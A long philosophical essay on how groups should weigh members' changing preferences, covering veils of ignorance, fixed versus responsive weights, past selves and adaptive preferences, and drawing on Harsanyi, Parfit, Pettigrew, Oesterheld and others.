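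Harsanyi thought the observer could decide this by empathy. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, explains that empathetic preferences are preferences between being Adam in one situation and being Eve in another. Harsanyi showed in 1977 that under mild conditions these preferences reduce to a rate at which Adam's units of utility trade against Eve's. *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* criticizes this account, arguing that nobody can fully put herself in the place of someone whose traits she couldn't acquire without ceasing to be herself. It proposes that the observer rely instead on sympathy, or care and concern for the other person, and accepts that different observers may compare people differently. If so, two honest people behind the same veil can disagree about the weights.

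In John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which made the veil of ignorance famous, the parties don't know the odds of ending up in each position, so they choose the arrangement whose worst position is least bad instead of taking averages. Rawls also measured positions by "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities and income, rather than by utility. For Ben, the change of measure matters more than the change of rule. If the group looked only at the lower of the two utilities, it would first choose Y, where the lower utility is 0.7, over X, where it is 0.5. Ann could still switch the choice to X by coming to like Y less, until she valued it at 0.3. If the group looked at income, changing her tastes would gain her nothing. But X and Y might leave everyone with the same rights and income, in which case the group couldn't use primary goods to choose between them.

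### Why a veil might prevent a contest

Once Ann knows that she is the one who prefers X, she would like a rule that lets her get X by coming to want Y less. Behind the veil, she is equally likely to be Ann or Ben. Judged by their original preferences, choosing X instead of Y makes Ann better off by 0.3 and Ben worse off by 0.5, so someone with an even chance of being either expects to lose 0.1.

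Ben can also change his preferences. If he and Ann each come to loathe the other's favourite, a group that uses the Nash solution is left with Z, and someone behind the veil would expect 0 instead of 0.85. The normalised sum does less damage, but the effort of changing is still wasted. Suppose Ann's value for Y falls to 0.3 and Ben's value for X falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Y wins by 1.3 to 1.1, as it would have if neither had changed, but Ann has now taught herself to dislike it.

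People behind a veil of ignorance therefore have good reason to choose a rule that makes it pointless to change their preferences to gain influence. None of them knows whose preferences will need extra weight, so none has a reason to insist on a loophole. This makes it easier for everyone to agree to the rule. Ann will be tempted again once she learns who she is, but the rule will still stop her from gaining influence this way if everyone keeps to it.

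### Agreeing on a rate before knowing the game

Even when people know who they are, they often don't know which decisions they will face together, and this gives them another reason to settle their weights early.

Suppose Ann and Ben will toss a coin. A large prize is worth 100 to the winner of the toss and nothing to the loser, while a small prize is worth 4 to the loser and nothing to the winner. They must agree on one of the prizes, or on a lottery between the two prizes, or neither person gets anything. If they bargain after the toss, both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give each prize a 50 per cent chance. The winner then expects 50 and the loser expects 2, so before the toss each expects 26. If they agree before the toss to count each other's units equally and choose whichever prize is worth more, the winner always gets the large prize, so each expects 50 before the toss.

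Let *a* and *b* be Ann's and Ben's utilities, and let *μ* be the positive number of Ann's units that count the same as one of Ben's. If they agree to maximise *a* + *μb* in every decision, they also maximise its expected value across all the decisions they might face. No other plan can give both of them more expected utility, because that would raise the expected total above its maximum.

Changing the rate from one decision to the next usually wastes something. Say the group counts one of Ben's units as worth one of Ann's on Monday and three of hers on Tuesday. If the options allow small adjustments, Ben could give up one unit on Tuesday so that Ann gains three, and Ann could give up two on Monday so that Ben gains two. Each would end up one unit better off. On this argument, new information should change which option the group picks but not how much each member counts. (The decisions have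 to be independent. Someone who has won a left shoe will want the right one more.)

This is a good argument for fixed weights, but it doesn't determine *μ*. Ann wants it low and Ben wants it high, and they can only settle it by bargaining. The argument also assumes that neither person's utility function changes. They are uncertain about the decisions they will face, not about their own tastes, so the argument doesn't show that they should keep the old rate when Ann starts to want different things.

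The LessWrong post *Gains from trade* offers a way to choose the rate. Each party's scale runs from 0, what it would have without a deal, to 1, what it would have if it controlled all the other's decisions. In the post's example, a galaxy-spanning republic meets a slug that may own one leaf. The republic could gain almost nothing by controlling the slug, so normalisation stretches that tiny gain across its whole scale, and the republic's preferences dominate the sum.

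The author defends this rule by assuming a kind of veil. Let *x* and *y* be the two players' payoffs on their normalised scales. A player who is equally likely to face any situation and its mirror image can expect (*x* + *y*)/2. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same amount, *h*. The proposed rule picks the outcome with the largest *x* + *y*, which can't be less than 2*h*, so the player can expect at least as much from it as from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

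One reader described a player who knows which two partners she might meet and would lose everything to one of them. The author replied that the argument assumed maximum ignorance, and that anyone who knew more could "start shopping around bargaining solutions". That is a large concession, because few people who negotiate are that ignorant. Another commenter objected that most agents have a rough idea of how they compare with their likely partners.

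The same commenter also predicted that people would modify their utility functions to attract transfers, using up a growing share of everyone's resources. Wei Dai's example in the same discussion shows the kind of preferences they would adopt. Alice and Bob each own one unit of a good. Alice values every unit equally. Bob values his first unit as much as she does, values anything beyond it only a ninth as much, and has no use for more than 1.9 units. Controlling Alice's share would therefore add only 0.1 to his utility, so the rule multiplies his utility by ten. Beyond Bob's first unit, the good now counts for 10/9 per unit if he gets it and 1 if Alice does, so he ends up with 1.9 of the two units. As with Ann's contentment with Z, Bob gains influence because he wants little more than he already has.

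Resources, like tastes, can distort the rule. If Alice and Carol both value every unit equally and Alice owns slightly more, the rule gives everything to Alice. Another reader pointed out that Alice would then have to turn down a gift that benefited them both if it left Carol slightly richer than her, since Carol would get everything. The reader suggested setting the default before anyone offers the gift, which amounts to choosing a reference date.

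People behind a veil of ignorance can agree on either the weights themselves or a formula for calculating them. Because they don't know their own tastes, they may approve a formula that treats everyone alike. But if the group recalculates the weights whenever someone's preferences change, members can change their preferences to get a larger weight. To prevent that, they have to agree on the weights and keep them fixed.

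### A compromise between strangers

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, considers parties who will never meet and can't communicate. He starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Some decision theorists think you should cooperate with an opponent who reasons much as you do, because your cooperating makes it more likely that the opponent cooperates too. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. Oesterheld applies it to civilisations in distant parts of a very large universe. If we take their values into account, some of them are more likely to take ours into account.

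He argues that all the civilisations should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their values. A civilisation that favours its own values must expect similar reasoners to favour theirs. Suppose each of two such civilisations can either gain 10 for itself or give the other 11. If both give extra weight to their own values, each may take the 10 when it could have received 11 from the other.

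Oesterheld mentions that an argument from behind a veil supports equal weights, but he recognises that "equal" means nothing without a unit. He rejects scaling every utility function from 0 to 1 because some parties would have no reason to accept it. One agent might care overwhelmingly about a state of the world that is rarely attainable. Another might divide outcomes into good and bad, with the available actions usually affecting which it gets. On the 0-to-1 scale, the first agent usually has little at stake, so the compromise nearly always serves the second. Oesterheld would prefer weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise. One promising candidate is variance normalisation, which scales each utility function by how much it typically varies.

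What people expect to gain depends on what they know, so new information can change these weights. In Oesterheld's example, one agent likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Tomorrow each will control a cake machine. Both machines will make the same single flavour, but the agents don't yet know which. Each can send a portion to himself or a portion 20 per cent larger to the other. If they choose their weights today, equal weights seem fair, and they will send all the cake to whoever likes the flavour more. If they wait and learn that the machines make vanilla, the strawberry lover will want double weight before he joins any compromise. The table shows what each would get if a portion is worth 2 to the agent who prefers that flavour and 1 to the other.

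| | Strawberry lover, vanilla lover (strawberry machine) | Strawberry lover, vanilla lover (vanilla machine) | Each expects beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1.5 |
| Weights chosen after they know the flavour | 2.4, 1.2 | 1.2, 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Weights chosen before they know the flavour | 4.4, 0 | 0, 4.4 | 2.2 |

Both agents do best, in expectation, by agreeing early and keeping to the agreement, although one of them will get nothing. Oesterheld calls such weights updateless because the agents don't revise them after learning more. He adds that information that would shift the weights can be harmful, and that it would be better to persuade people to become updateless before they learn it.

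His approach also suggests a reason not to start a contest in self-modification. He discusses agents who might rewrite how they make decisions so that they can defect while everyone else cooperates. If an agent's choices tend to match other people's, she should expect them to rewrite themselves if she does, and she will then face more defection. The same may apply to preferences. If Ben reasons as Ann does, her decision to talk herself out of liking Y is evidence that he is talking himself out of liking X. But if they reason differently, this gives Ann little reason to hold back.

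The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with reducing suffering, later published a follow-up on its blog, *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR stands for this kind of multiverse-wide cooperation). It explains updateless compromise with two brothers who share a pizza. Before they knew who would be hungrier, agreeing to give the hungrier brother more would have been better for both, in expectation, than cutting the pizza in half, even though an equal split seems fair. An updateless pair would act as if they had made that agreement, even if they never did.

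The author warns that the discussion is probably confused in places, and ends up sceptical. People may not be able to follow through once they find themselves on the losing side. There also may not be a true original position, because even someone who has thought little about the matter will have a rough idea whether their values stand to gain. The author points out that someone who commits because they have a good feeling about their chances can't expect people without that feeling to do the same. The commenter on the slug and the galaxy made a similar objection, which applies to any veil that people only imagine.

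### The standards people bring with them

Even people who forget their own interests need a standard for comparing one person with another. Binmore thinks people use something like a veil of ignorance every day, mostly without noticing, to settle small questions such as who goes through a door first or whose turn it is to wash the dishes. He asks how they acquire the standards they use. A group worried about strategic change needs to know whether people could acquire a standard because it suits them.

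Suppose the group asks Ann and Ben how much a unit of Ann's utility should count when a unit of Ben's counts for 1, and averages their answers. X beats Y only if the average is above about 1.67. Both answer honestly, Ann with 2 and Ben with 1, so the average is 1.5 and Y wins, although X would have been better by Ann's standard. If Ann came to believe that the answer was 2.5, the average would rise to 1.75 and X would win. She would feel the same about every option and would have changed only her view of how much her feelings should count.

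One can test such standards with the idea of a Nash equilibrium, which Binmore defines as a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to all the others'. Standards are stable if nobody could do better, judged by the standard they now hold, by going behind the veil with a different one. Ann and Ben fail this test. If both had believed the answer was 1, they would have passed, because the group would already be choosing what each thought best, and a different belief could only make its choice worse by their present standard.

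They would also pass if both believed the answer was 2, or 10. Stability therefore doesn't show that a standard is fair. If everyone in a group has grown up thinking that Ann matters ten times as much as Ben, they may go behind the veil, find that nobody wants to cheat, and agree on very unequal weights.

### What an agreed weight leaves open

Suppose the group settles on weights that everybody accepts. The weights freeze the scale of Ann's preferences but not what she prefers. She can therefore no longer gain by becoming satisfied with Z, but she can still make X win by coming to dislike Y.

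An agreed weight also doesn't settle the choice when Ann's preferences change completely. Suppose she now likes Z best and X least, with Y a fifth of the way up from X to Z. Her new utilities for X, Y and Z could be 0, 0.2 and 1, or equally well 0, 2 and 10. Ben's are still 0.5, 1 and 0. If Ann has a weight of 1, Y beats Z by 1.2 to 1 with the first set, but Z beats Y by 10 to 3 with the second.

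The original agreement set how many of Ben's units one of Ann's *old* units was worth, so it doesn't help unless somebody also fixes a rate between her old units and her new ones. The group could normalise Ann's new utilities from 0 to 1, but then she can again gain by becoming more content. It could instead measure her new preferences against outside reference points, such as a free lunch and a broken leg. That might work for small changes, but someone who has changed as much as Ann may also feel differently about the reference points.

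A single old weight gives the group too little information about how to weigh new preferences. Harsanyi's observer could in theory solve this by comparing lives lived with every possible set of preferences, which would give the group a weight for anything Ann might come to want. But Ann could then consult the list of weights before deciding which preferences to acquire. If the observer believes that connoisseurs feel things deeply and ascetics hardly at all, she has a reason to become a connoisseur. Giving every set of preferences the same range from worst to best would remove that particular incentive, but it would amount to using the 0-to-1 scale again.

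Weights that don't depend on preferences at all might avoid all this. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) describes a process that generates such weights without anybody choosing them. Several AI models, each with its own preference data, repeatedly revise their answers to the same question. In each round, a model moves towards answers that score well by its own data, but incurs a penalty for moving away from an anchor. In one version, each model's anchor is a weighted average of the current positions of the models it observes, and it scores answers against a fixed benchmark. The temperature, *β*, sets the size of the penalty, so a model with a higher temperature stays closer to its anchor.

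Vojnović proves that in this version all the models end up with the answer with the highest weighted sum of their rewards. Each model's weight is *π*/*β*, where *π* is its share of the network's long-run attention. Neither number depends on what the model prefers, so changing its preferences can't change its weight.

It could, however, change how cautious it is. Vojnović doesn't consider models that choose their own temperatures, but his formula shows what they would gain. In his example, a central model with a quarter of the influence gives one answer a reward of 6. Two other models, which share the remaining three quarters, both give the same rival answer a reward of 1. At equal temperatures the first answer wins, by 1.5 to 0.75. If the other two cut their temperatures to less than half, their answer wins. If the central model then cuts its own temperature by the same proportion, the first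 answer wins again, and none of the models has gained anything. The outcome depends on each model's rewards divided by its temperature, so halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the rewards, and the problem of the missing unit remains.

Vojnović also studies a version in which the models judge each answer by how often it beats the answers their neighbours currently favour. A strong preference can then count for no more than a certain win, which limits what a model could gain by strengthening its preferences. With the same rewards, the two mild models now prevail over the central one. But the temperatures still affect the weights, so less cautious models still count for more. Weights that ignore preferences are only safe if members can't control the other things that determine those weights.

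### Whether people behind a veil would want a freeze

Someone behind the veil doesn't know what she will want in ten years, so she may prefer a rule that adjusts when her preferences change to the fixed rules that the veil has so far served to justify. She might be the person who tries Y, finds she can't bear it, and needs the group to take her new preference into account.

The brothers' agreement about the pizza is a rule of this kind. Their weights never change, since each brother's enjoyment always counts equally, but the hungrier one gets more because he will enjoy it more. Freezing their preferences at last month's dinner would defeat the agreement's purpose, because the other brother may have been hungrier then.

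Their rule is also easy to exploit. If the hungrier brother gets six of the eight slices, either brother can skip lunch to get more pizza. If both do, each gets four slices, the same as under an even split, but both have missed lunch. The brothers can foresee this from behind the veil, but they might still prefer the responsive rule if they expected to skip lunch only occasionally or could find a way to discourage it.

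Binmore gives an example from nature of sharing that responds to need. Vampire bats die if they go several nights without blood, and a bat that has fed will sometimes share with a hungry one, even if they aren't related. Sharing insures each bat against bad luck in the hunt. It has to respond to present hunger to do this, because having been well fed last month doesn't save a bat that is starving tonight. Bats limit abuse instead by being much more likely to help those that have helped them before. Binmore also describes people in foraging societies who share food, especially meat, on fairly equal terms but secretly hoard it when they think they can get away with it. Neighbours who find out punish them. These examples show that a rule that responds to need can survive some cheating, though they don't show what people would choose behind a real veil.

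Whether they would choose a responsive rule depends partly on how often people change honestly. Suppose Ann's value for Y falls from 0.7 to 0.3. If she came to dislike Y through experience, switching to X gains the group 0.2 by her new preferences. If she did it to win, switching loses the group 0.2 by her old ones, assuming that those are the ones that should count in that case. With these numbers, someone behind the veil should prefer a responsive rule if more than half of such changes are honest. More generally, if a fraction *q* of changes are honest, each honest change that the group follows gains *g*, and each strategic one loses *l*, the responsive rule is better when

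*qg* > (1 − *q*)*l*.

However, *q* depends on the rule. A group that rewards strategic changes will see more of them, so its members can't estimate *q* from behavior in a group that ignores changes. They also have to consider how long the rule will last. People have little time to change honestly in a committee that meets twice and much more in a marriage, so the same person behind the veil could sensibly choose a freeze for the committee and a responsive rule for the marriage.

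## The case for counting what people want now

Someone behind a veil might pick a responsive rule as a bet that most changes will be honest. The firmest defenders of present preferences instead think a group should satisfy a preference because it matters to the person who holds it. On this view, choosing Y benefits Ann only while she wants it, so counting her old wish after she has stopped wanting Y benefits nobody.

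Suppose that after years of living with Y, both Ann and Ben come to prefer X. If their group has frozen their earlier preferences, it will keep choosing Y even though every member now prefers X.

### Music for a fiftieth birthday

Philosophers have mostly argued about past preferences within a single person's life. On the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare, a person's life goes well to the extent that he gets what he wants. Richard Brandt once defended this theory but gave it up because he saw no satisfactory way for it to handle desires that change. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, illustrates the problem with a man who has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life. A week before the party his tastes change, and from then on he wants easy listening. If his old desires count too, it seems his friends would benefit him most by playing music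 he no longer likes.

Looking only at what a person wants at the moment of decision can also go wrong. In Heathwood's other example, a man wants pushpin (a children's game) today, but from tomorrow he will want poetry for the rest of his life. Giving him pushpin for ever would not be good for him. Heathwood therefore counts a desire only if the person gets the thing while he still wants it, which favours easy listening for the first man and poetry for the second. On this view, past desires add nothing to anyone's welfare, though Heathwood notes that they are often decent evidence of what a person wants now or will want later.

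For a group, the repair means the present-preference rule works best when a decision's effects are short-lived. A committee choosing tonight's music can ask people what they want tonight. If it is choosing a bridge that will stand for eighty years, the preferences of the people in the room are only a small part of what counts under Heathwood's theory.

Some philosophers hope to avoid the problem by asking what people would want if they were fully informed, since those desires might never change. Heathwood doubts this, because a fully informed person's tastes could still change. If Heathwood is right, even a group that extrapolated its members' wishes from a reference date, as Yudkowsky proposed, could serve wishes that its members had outgrown.

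Rønnow-Rasmussen's *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences* gives a case closer to Ann and Ben's. Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed selling, but she recently changed her mind and would now mildly like him to sell. If only the strength of a preference matters, her old one outweighs her new one and Tom should keep the house. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds this hard to accept, because his sister would actually feel frustrated, for the sake of a wish she has given up. He also imagines a choice between a world of living beings who are getting the experiences they want and a world where everybody has died but the things they wanted exist. If the dead wanted those things strongly enough, counting by strength favours the second world.

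Counting only the pleasure people feel when they get what they want would rule out such results, but it would also dismiss many wishes people have now. Rønnow-Rasmussen wants his daughters to be happy whether or not he ever knows that they are, and most people have preferences of this kind. A defender of present preferences should therefore argue that old wishes are worthless because nobody holds them any longer, rather than because nobody will enjoy their fulfilment.

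### Desires that were meant to last

But some people want their present desires to prevail even after they have lost them. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes such desires from those we want fulfilled only if we still have them. If I want to swim when the moon rises, for example, I probably want to do so only if I still feel like it then. Nobody wrongs me by ignoring this wish after it has passed.

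His contrasting case is a man who works for fifty years to save Venice and pays regularly into a fund for its preservation. He wants the city saved, and wants to be one of its saviours, even if he later stops caring. Then a new passion takes hold of him and he does stop caring. On the view that he should fulfil the desires of his whole life, and that strong desires count for more the longer they last, it may be irrational for him to stop paying, although he will never again want to pay. (Doing this sum at all would be difficult. *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* points out that somebody would have to compare the strength of desires held at different times and for different durations.)

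Parfit thinks it matters how a person lost the desire. If the man now believes that saving Venice was never worthwhile, he can reasonably ignore his old desire, since it rested on a judgement he rejects. But people also lose desires without rejecting the judgements behind them. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting it. He lost the desire without deciding that poetry was less important. Even so, he says, most of us would find it hard to believe that he has a strong reason to write poems now.

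This supports the present-preference rule, but it also weakens the case for counting future preferences. Parfit is arguing against the view that a rational person gives equal weight to every part of his own life. Someone who drops past desires because they are past has admitted that it matters *when* a person has a desire, which makes it harder to explain why future desires should count as much as present ones. Similarly, a group that ignores what its members wanted ten years ago needs some other reason to care what they will want in ten years, when they will still be paying for the bridge.

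The dead are a separate case because they stopped wanting things without changing their minds. Parfit thinks it is defensible either to say or to deny that the man's life went worse if Venice is destroyed after his death. A group could therefore honour a dead member's wishes and still ignore wishes that living members have abandoned.

Bruckner argues in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* that satisfying a desire someone no longer has can still affect that person's well-being. If so, choosing Y now might do some good for the earlier Ann who wanted it, and the group would have to decide how much she should count.

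### What a past self can claim

Richard Pettigrew has an answer to this question that carries over easily to groups, because he thinks of a person as a kind of group whose members are her selves at different times. In Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the person choosing should pick the act *a* with the highest value of

V(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *a*) × [α₁U₁(*s*) + α₂U₂(*s*) + … + αₙUₙ(*s*)],

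where P(*s* | *a*) is the probability that *a* leads to outcome *s*, each U is the utility function of one of her selves, and each α is the weight of that self. (He also lets the weights differ from one outcome to another.) Brandt thought it strange for people to decide partly on the basis of what they wanted ten years ago. In Pettigrew's terms, Brandt would set the α of every past self to zero. Pettigrew sets out to find at least one case where that is wrong.

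Bill has been an atheist all his life and has valued facing death without the comfort of religion, but now that he is dying, he is terrified and wants a priest. Many people feel that he shouldn't call one. Pettigrew agrees, because he thinks Bill still has his old values and would be acting against them out of fear, much as someone who cares about his health may reach for another chocolate. On this view, the case doesn't show that values a person no longer holds still count. Pettigrew contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, has a car accident on the way home and asks for a priest as she dies. Few people would want to refuse her, because her values have really changed.

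If that is right, deathbed cases give a group reason to distinguish what members value now from what they do in a panic, but no reason to use old preferences. Outsiders may find that distinction difficult to make, since Bill and Brenda make the same request. A record of what Bill wanted last year could help, but only as evidence of what he values now, and a similar record for Brenda would mislead anyone who used it to judge her present values.

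Pettigrew finds a better case for giving weight to past preferences in what people owe to those who made sacrifices for them. In one of his examples, Roshni's grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her. Roshni leans slightly against going to university, but she knows that her grandmother, who has died, would have wanted her to go. It seems reasonable for Roshni to let this tip the balance. In another example, Blandine wanted to be a musician for years and switched to particle physics two weeks ago. Her earlier selves stayed at home to study while their friends went out, and without their work she would have no university place to accept. Pettigrew argues that she may give their love of music some weight, and that in some circumstances she must.

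He doesn't give a number for how much weight past selves should get, but he says what it depends on. Past selves have no claim if the benefit they passed on was unjust. The greater their sacrifice, the more weight they should get, and the worse it would be to ignore them. If the present self couldn't refuse the benefit, the obligation is weaker, but the weight stays the same. He is unsure whether the size of the benefit matters. He doesn't think reason requires a person to weigh all her selves equally, since someone who did might feel alienated from her own decisions.

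Pettigrew also considers people who make sacrifices so that others will owe them something. He calls this moral blackmail and says it creates no debt. A person who expects a return, or who would get one if the plan worked, has made an investment, not a sacrifice. So if Roshni's grandmother taught her so that she would go to university, Roshni owes her nothing for that. Roshni has a debt only if her grandmother wanted her to be free to choose.

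This supports freezing preferences less than it first appears to. A freeze most helps a past self who wanted to control what happened later, and on Pettigrew's account that past self has the weakest claim. If the young Blandine practised so that the older one would have to be a musician, she was investing too.

Another of Pettigrew's examples gives stronger support for counting past preferences. A group of captives take turns making all the decisions, so only one of them has any power at a time. Pettigrew thinks that whoever is in charge must consider the others' preferences because the others can't decide for themselves, whether or not they have made any sacrifices. He remarks that a person's successive selves are in a similar position, since power passes from earlier selves to later ones. One can reply that the waiting captives still have their preferences and will have to live with the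 result, while the Blandine who loved music is gone.

A group could borrow his approach by splitting Ann's single weight between what she wanted on a reference date and what she wants now. Suppose the two count equally and she has come to value Y at 0.3 instead of 0.7. Y then counts as 0.5 for her, and X and Y tie at 1.5 each. To get X, she would have to lower her value for Y below 0.3, whereas before the split anything below 0.5 was enough. If more than five sevenths of her weight stayed with her past preferences, she couldn't get X this way even if she came to think Y as bad as Z. But someone who honestly came to hate Y would face the same obstacle, so splitting the weight makes manipulation harder only by giving less weight to what everyone wants now.

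### Correcting old mistakes

Another argument for counting present preferences is that a group bound to its past preferences can't correct its errors. In Yudkowsky's example, Americans in 1800 would have vetoed interracial marriage, and freezing preferences then would have made the veto permanent.

Writing exceptions into the freeze wouldn't help. Parfit notes that if I expect to change my mind about something in particular, and believe that my later view will be better justified, I have in effect changed my mind already. Similarly, a group has already corrected the errors it knows about, so a freeze would preserve only the errors that nobody can yet list as exceptions.

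This argument assumes that later values tend to be better, but people in every age are inclined to think this of their own values. In the LessWrong post *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, cousin_it asked what evidence there is that values have progressed rather than drifted, apart from our values being good by their own standards. If drift explains most of the change, people in 2200 will be just as pleased with their values as we are with ours, whatever those values are.

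A reader called jimrandomh answered that people decide what *ought* to be partly with the same methods they use to find out what *is*, and that these methods must have improved, because people have become much better at finding out what is. He added that we should reject a value that survives only through historical accident and habit, if any society without it would turn it down after hearing it explained. cousin_it objected that this might rule out every value that doesn't directly help spread our genes. Another reader, DanArmak, pointed out that many believers know they would worship a different god if they had been swapped at birth, and their faith is no weaker for it.

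In the same thread, Perplexed, who thought drift played a big part, accepted jimrandomh's point that a mixture of progress and drift is still an improvement on balance, unless the starting point was special. But he mentioned the worry that unchecked drift could eventually reverse a group's goals altogether. Letting values change is therefore riskier for a group that began with good ones than for a group with terrible ones, which has little to lose, but both groups are likely to believe that they began with good values.

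There are two ways to identify an improvement without assuming that the newer values are better. One is to ask whether the change came from better information. Suppose a town bans a dye because people believe it is poisonous, then learns that it is harmless and lifts the ban. The people who voted for the ban would have lifted it too if they had known the dye was harmless, so the change was a correction by their own standards.

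The other is to ask whether the change removed a contradiction. Many Americans in 1800 believed both that all men are created equal and that some men could own others, and those beliefs contradict each other. But a slaveholder could also have removed the contradiction by giving up on equality. To call abolition a correction by these Americans' own standards, one also has to show that they would have kept their belief in equality after thinking it through.

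Both tests leave out many changes. The man who went from rock and roll to easy listening learned no new facts and removed no contradiction. The argument from progress can justify counting corrections, but not everything people now want. The case for counting his new taste in music has to rest on the earlier claim that a preference matters because somebody has it.

People's judgement does not always improve with time, either. Parfit observes that many poets make worse and worse selections from their own work in successive editions. He is also drawn to the sceptical thought that it is arrogant to assume I am more likely to be right now than I was before. But he notices that the same doubt applies to assuming I am more likely to be right than other people. If a group gives its members' former values a vote because they were as likely to be right as their current ones, it should also give a vote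 to outsiders who are as likely to be right. Few groups that want to freeze their preferences would agree to that.

### When the group's choices change its members

So far, members' preferences have changed for reasons outside the group's control, but a group's own decisions also shape what its members want. Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, study a planner who repeatedly makes decisions for such a group. They have automated decision systems in mind, though the mathematics would apply equally to a government.

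At each step, the planner knows every member's current utility function. It picks an option and receives a reward that depends on the option and those utilities. The members' preferences may then change, with probabilities that the planner knows and that depend only on their current preferences and the option chosen.

The planner's reward has to satisfy four conditions. First, if everybody prefers one option to another, the preferred option must get a higher reward. Second, the ranking of two options must depend only on how much members value those two. Third, multiplying everybody's utilities by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of one member's utilities, must not change the ranking. Fourth, it must not matter which member has which preferences. Kulkarni and Neth adapt a theorem from 1977 to prove that a reward meets these conditions exactly when it ranks the options,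 for any given set of preferences, by the unweighted sum of utilities. The third condition assumes that all the members' utilities share a unit, so the result doesn't solve the problem of finding one.

They then ask which plan is best over time. They assume that the value of a plan is

reward now + γ × expected value of continuing the plan,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The best plan therefore maximises the expected total of present and future rewards, after discounting.

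Such a planner may overrule everybody. Suppose a village holds one concert a year, and each year of folk music is worth 5 to the villagers in total. Opera would be worth 3 this year, but the villagers would come to love it after one season, and it would be worth 8 every year from then on. If γ is 0.9, folk music for ever is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, while opera is worth 3 + 0.9 × 80 = 75. The planner chooses opera, even if every villager now prefers folk. Kulkarni and Neth accept results of this kind, but David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia had earlier held that an organisation should never choose something when all its members prefer another option.

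The villagers may be grateful later. But the formula counts high utilities regardless of how people came to have them, so the planner also has a reason to make people easier to please, which was DanielLC's worry. Kulkarni and Neth don't discuss this incentive.

Their four conditions don't require this incentive. Each condition only constrains how the planner ranks options given one set of preferences, and none determines how to compare a reward under today's preferences with a reward under tomorrow's. Kulkarni and Neth are therefore wrong to say that ranking options by the sum is equivalent to the stronger requirement that the reward rise with the sum in the same way whatever people's preferences are. Suppose the reward is instead the sum for the chosen option minus the sum for whichever option is best by the members' present preferences. This reward meets all four conditions. The planner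 can always earn 0, the highest possible reward, by choosing what people now like best, so it never gains by changing what they want and never lets the villagers discover opera.

A group that follows present preferences has to choose between these planners. One counts future preferences today and so has a reason to create pleasant ones. The other respects what members want at each moment but ignores what its choices will do to them. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who knows that he will prefer being single if he marries and being married if he stays single. Under this second planner, a group in that position would reverse every decision as soon as it had made it.

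### Ben's loss

In Kulkarni and Neth's model, members' preferences change only by chance or because of what the planner does, but Ann changes hers on purpose. Once she has talked herself out of liking Y in order to win, a defender of present preferences has to call X the right choice, although Ben bears the loss. The defender can say that Ann did it deliberately, but the sum doesn't include her reasons for changing. It would also be odd for him to appeal to her old liking for Y after arguing that the birthday party should ignore a lifetime's liking for rock and roll.

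Before Ann began, present preferences favoured Y, so if the group had seen what she was planning, it could have stopped her by voting to freeze everyone's preferences. Doing so would have meant giving up the present-preference rule. If the group kept the rule and let members reconsider the freeze later, Ann's new preferences would count in that vote too, and the group would end the freeze.

Ben's only other recourse is a change in his own present preferences. He might resent losing to a manoeuvre so much that he comes to value X at less than 0.3. Y would then win again, because the group would count his resentment like any other feeling, even if he had worked himself up on purpose. A defender of present preferences would have no more reason to object to Ben than to Ann.

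## The case for counting some changes and not others

As a middle position, a group can record everyone's preferences on a reference date and update a member's record only when a change passes some test of legitimacy, but finding such a test is hard.

Suppose Ann valued Y at 0.7 when the group recorded preferences in January, but values it at 0.3 by June. She may have wanted X to win and spent the spring dwelling on Y's faults, or she may have read a report on the local water, learned that Y would contaminate a neighbour's well, and liked Y less for that reason. If the group counts the change, X wins by 1.5 to 1.3 in both cases, so a test that distinguishes them has to use something besides the numbers.

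### Would she have changed anyway?

The group could count a change in Ann's preferences only if she would have changed even without gaining influence. This would exclude a change she made in order to win, since she would otherwise have had no reason to make it. Her worry about the well would count if it came from reading the report, because she would have worried even if nobody had ever asked for her opinion. So would a change in a member who simply came to love another member.

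Asking this question reveals some cases that asking about Ann's motives would miss. If a cousin who wants X spends the spring turning Ann against Y, Ann's own motives are innocent, but the cousin wouldn't have gone to the trouble if Ann's preferences carried no weight. The question also works when only part of a change is strategic. If Ann would have cooled on Y to 0.55 anyway, and pushed herself down to 0.3 to win, the group can use 0.55, and Y wins by 1.55 to 1.5.

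The test goes wrong when someone learns the truth for a bad reason. Suppose Ann read the water report only because she was looking for ammunition. Without the prospect of influence she would never have opened it and would still value Y at 0.7, so under the test her change doesn't count. But her motive has no bearing on whether the well is safe. A better question is whether she would have changed if she'd had the same information and no influence. That version counts a change caused by the report, whatever led her to read it, and still excludes one caused by spending the spring dwelling on Y's faults.

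### Does she accept how she came to want it?

According to *Autonomy and History* (Weimer 2014), philosophers of autonomy, or self-government, commonly hold that a desire is autonomous only if it has the right sort of history. For Ann, the test is whether she can look at how she came to dislike Y and accept that process.

Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives a famous example of a preference with a bad history. In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If a group simply added up what its members want, keeping the grapes from him would count as no loss, even though he stopped wanting them only because he expected not to get them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, and asks why people's wants should decide what a society does if the decision they expect has already shaped those wants.

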